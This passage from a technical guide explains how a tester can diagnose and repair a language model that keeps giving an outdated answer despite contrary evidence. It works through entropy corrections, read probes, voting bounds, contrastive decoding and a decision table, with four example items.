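*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed et al., 2025) found that uncorrected entropy was too low at the usual ten samples. The paper tested the Chao–Shen estimator, which estimates the total probability of unseen answers from the number of answers that appear only once. The paper's own variant had a lower average squared error than uncorrected entropy for all 20 combinations of model and question set. For B, the Chao–Shen estimate is 2.82 bits.

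Neither correction changes the estimate for A or C, because identical answers give no evidence of answers the sample missed. For D, Miller–Madow gives 1.03 bits, which exceeds the 1-bit maximum for two answers. The correction also fails when the sample is small relative to the number of categories. *Intrinsic Information-Theoretic Analysis of ReLU Nets* (2026) describes a related use in which it made some estimates negative. The corrections matter little here, since B has far more spread than D with or without them.

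### Item A: the old answer every time

Zero spread shows only that the answer is stable. The model could be answering "Wolf" because of a stale prior or because it can't read the report. The tester rewords the question and draws 20 more samples. All 20 answers are "Wolf," so the original wording probably isn't the cause. Then the tester asks in 20 separate conversations, "Whom does the report name as governor?" The model answers "Shapiro" every time.

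This read probe makes a reading failure unlikely. But *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* (2026), a study of models that choose actions, cautions that correct answers to factual probes don't prove that the failure lies purely in the decision. The tester therefore also runs the control, which uses a report with the same layout about an invented province. If the model correctly names the invented province's governor, the tester diagnoses a stale prior.

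Majority voting can't fix this failure. Even if the model named Shapiro in 14% of samples, Shapiro would win a majority of 25 votes less than once in 100,000 attempts. A fix has to reduce the influence of the old belief. *CUB* (2025) groups methods for changing how models use evidence into further training, prompting, changes to internal components and changes to how the program chooses words. The easiest to apply is an instruction to answer only from the report, which worked almost every time in the three-regimes study.

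With an open model, the tester can also use contrastive decoding, which compares the model's word probabilities with and without the report. Jiang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Context-Aware to Conflict-Aware*, show that several versions of this method follow one formula. If $\ell_0$ is the logarithm of the odds of Shapiro against Wolf without the report, and $\ell_E$ is the same quantity with it, the adjusted log-odds are

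$$\ell(\tau) = (1-\tau)\,\ell_0 + \tau\,\ell_E$$

A $\tau$ of 1 doesn't change the answer the model gives when it has the report, and a larger $\tau$ amplifies the difference the report made. Suppose the report raises Shapiro's probability from 0.1% to 1%. A $\tau$ of 2, a common setting, raises it only to 9%, and Shapiro doesn't overtake Wolf until $\tau$ reaches about 3. If the report made no difference, no value of $\tau$ would help.

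Strong settings also make answers worse. Jiang, Wu and colleagues tested four small models on questions where the learned answer was wrong and the document was right. Ordinary decoding gave exactly the right answer in 60 to 91% of cases, but a $\tau$ of 2 reduced this to between 22 and 71%. Some answers continued past the name, and others stopped after the first word.

### Item B: many different answers

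Entropy has risen from zero to 2.56 bits, which suggests noisy reading, and the names support this. Eleven of the 13 wrong answers are names other than Wolf, and most of them look like Shapiro. The two Wolf answers may come from samples in which the model couldn't make out the name and relied on memory. Repeating the test with a sharper scan, or with the same report as plain text, would show whether the scan is the problem. If the wrong names largely disappear and Shapiro becomes the usual answer, the model was misreading the original scan.

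A sharper copy is also the best repair, but if none exists, a vote will probably work. Shapiro has only 35% of the samples, but the next names have only 15% each. *CITE* (2026) notes that a leading answer can fall short of an absolute majority, so the tester shouldn't require one.

*Self-Consistency from Only Two Samples* (2026) checks whether a lead will last by comparing the top two answers. If they have $v_1$ and $v_2$ votes and neither was favored beforehand, the leader's true share of their combined votes has a Beta$(v_1+1, v_2+1)$ distribution. For a lead of 7 to 3, the probability that this share exceeds one half is 89%. This somewhat overstates B's chance of staying ahead because the comparison ignores the other names, including another with three votes.

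Li and Long (2026), in *Anytime-Valid PAC-Bayes Certificates for Adaptive Test-Time Scaling*, give a limit on how often a larger vote would fail. If the correct answer has share $p_1$, the runner-up has share $p_2$ and there are $m$ possible answers, a vote over $b$ samples is wrong with probability at most

$$(m-1)\left[1-\left(\sqrt{p_1}-\sqrt{p_2}\right)^2\right]^b$$

If the shares in B are correct, the limit is 8% for 100 samples. For 20 samples it exceeds 100%, so it provides no assurance.

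Voting doesn't improve the model's reading, and the most common answer might be wrong for another blurred report. A developer could instead train the model to read better. Kim and colleagues first trained models on read probes, then rewarded them for answering the original questions correctly. With the necessary evidence supplied, Qwen3-VL-8B's accuracy rose from 62.4% to 74.2%. Rewards alone raised it to 73.7%, so training on read probes added little in that test. It added about three points when the evidence came from automatic retrieval systems.

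### Item C: the same new answer every time

Item C has the same entropy as A, but "Shapira" is neither the learned answer nor the evidence answer. This suggests a shared misreading, although the tester should first check that the report doesn't contain a typing error.

Drawing more samples from the same scan would not help. In *Disagreement-Based Cross-Model Routing for Implicit Video Question Answering* (2026), a vote over three runs of a Gemini model scored 77.4%, compared with 78.5% for a single ordinary run. On the questions the vote got wrong, two or more runs often contained the same misreading, which then won the vote.

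Instead, the tester renders the report in 20 slightly different ways, changing the font, resolution or position on the page, and draws one answer from each. Suppose the answers are Shapiro 8, Shapira 5, Shepard 3, Shaw 2 and Sharpe 2. Entropy has risen from zero to 2.10 bits, so the error depends on how the report looks. The changes should be small because, as Ta and colleagues explain, large ones test how the model responds to a different input rather than how it reads the original.

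The tester can fix this by voting across the varied versions instead of across samples of one version. Shapiro leads by 8 to 5, which under the Beta rule gives only a 79% chance that the lead is real, so the tester should add more versions before relying on it. A second model could also help. Tan and colleagues examined questions on which Qwen2.5-14B gave the same wrong answer in every sample, and found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of them. Those questions came without documents, so the figure may not hold for misreadings.

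### Item D: the old answer and the new one

In D, the model's uptake of the evidence is mixed, since it sometimes follows the report and sometimes its old belief. It answered Wolf eleven times and Shapiro, the name in the report, nine times, and it gave no other name. A tester who saw only the fairly high entropy of 0.99 bits might blame misreading, because eleven answers of "Shapira" and nine of "Shapiro" would give the same figure.

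A partly legible report could still produce this split, so the tester should repeat the read probe 20 times and then try a sharper copy. If the probe passes every time and the sharper copy makes little difference, the diagnosis holds. If the sharper copy makes Shapiro much more common, poor legibility was part of the problem. With 20 samples of each copy, Shapiro would have to rise from 9 to at least 16 for the difference to be significant at the 5% level (Fisher's exact test).

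Voting is unlikely to fix the error because the model gives the wrong answer, Wolf, more often than the correct one. If the true shares are 55% for Wolf and 45% for the correct answer, a vote over 25 samples is right 31% of the time, and a vote over 101 is right 16% of the time. Li and Long found a similar problem in mathematics, with no document involved. On 6.6% of 500 problems, GPT-4.1-mini gave the correct answer at least once in nine attempts, but a wrong answer got more votes.

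The lead of 11 to 9 is also too small to trust. Wolf's true share could be from 32 to 77% (a two-sided 95% interval), and it would take about 400 samples to show that a share of 55% is above one half. But the tester doesn't need to know which name is ahead, because telling the model to use only the report is a sensible first repair in either case.

Contrastive decoding suits D better than A because in D the report has already shifted the model's probabilities a long way. If Shapiro had a 1% probability without the report and 45% with it, a moderate $\tau$ of 1.5 would raise the 45% to 88%. The adaptive method that Jiang, Wu and colleagues propose would instead lower the 45%, because it favors the report only when the model is more confident with it than without it. The probability of the leading answer falls from 99% to 55% when the report is added, so the method would set $\tau$ to about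 0.76 and cut Shapiro's probability to 22%. The method is for cases where nobody knows whether the document is true, so a tester who has verified the report can choose a fixed $\tau$ instead.

### Decision table

The table applies when the model gives the old answer consistently without the evidence and the tester has confirmed that the evidence is true.

| Answers with the evidence | Result of further tests | Verdict | Repair to try first |
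|---|---|---|---|
| Old answer every time | Read probe and invented-subject report both pass | Stale prior | Instruct the model to use only the evidence |
| Old answer every time | Read probe fails, and a clearer copy corrects the answer | Noisy reading, with memory filling the gap | Supply a clearer copy |
| Many new wrong answers | A clearer copy makes the evidence answer common | Noisy reading | Supply a clearer copy, or vote if the evidence answer leads |
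| One new wrong answer every time | Answers scatter or become correct across new renderings | Shared misreading | Vote across varied renderings |
| One new wrong answer every time | Nothing changes across new renderings | Undetermined | Check the document and answer key, then try another model |
| Old answer and evidence answer | Read probe passes, and a clearer copy changes little | Mixed uptake | Instruct the model to use only the evidence |
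| Old answer and evidence answer | A clearer copy makes the evidence answer much more common | Noisy reading contributes | Supply a clearer copy |

### The order of tests by cost

1. Check the log to confirm that the evidence reached the model, and sort the existing answers by meaning. Neither step needs new samples.
2. Run the read probe, which takes one short question and 20 samples.
3. Reword the question and draw another 20 samples.
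4. Make clearer or varied copies of the evidence, check that people can read them, and draw at least 20 samples.
5. Write a report with a different name or an invented subject, which a person then has to check.
6. Run the same inputs on a second model, preferably from another developer and with a different training cutoff.
7. Examine the model's internal activity, or compare copies trained with different seeds. These tests require access that most testers don't have.

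Sampling is usually the cheap part of the diagnosis. Li and Long paid $14.28 for 38,871 answers from GPT-4.1-mini, or less than a cent per 20 answers, although long documents and larger models cost more. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) suggests adding samples only until the entropy estimate is good enough. This saves money across many questions, but the 14% bound then no longer applies because it requires a fixed number of samples.

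### When the verdict is "undetermined"

A tester should set each test's passing standard before seeing the results. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), an audit of decision models' stated error rates, uses a three-way rule that also works here. A result passes if its whole 95% interval lies on the right side of the threshold, fails if the whole interval lies on the wrong side, and is otherwise undetermined. Suppose the tester requires a model to read the report correctly more than 80% of the time. A score of 20 out of 20 passes because its interval starts at 83%, but 19 out of 20 is undetermined because its interval starts at 75%.

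The verdict should also be "undetermined" in any of these cases:

- The model gives the old answer every time, and the tester can't run a read probe or obtain a clearer copy.
- The read probe fails, but a clearer copy doesn't correct the answer. *Reading Right, Acting Wrong* notes that a wrong answer to a probe doesn't prove that the misread fact caused the failure.
- The read probe passes, but the model also fails on the invented subject. It may be reasoning badly or misunderstanding the question.
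- The question has only two possible answers.
- The evidence doesn't settle the question, or the hosted model changed between tests.
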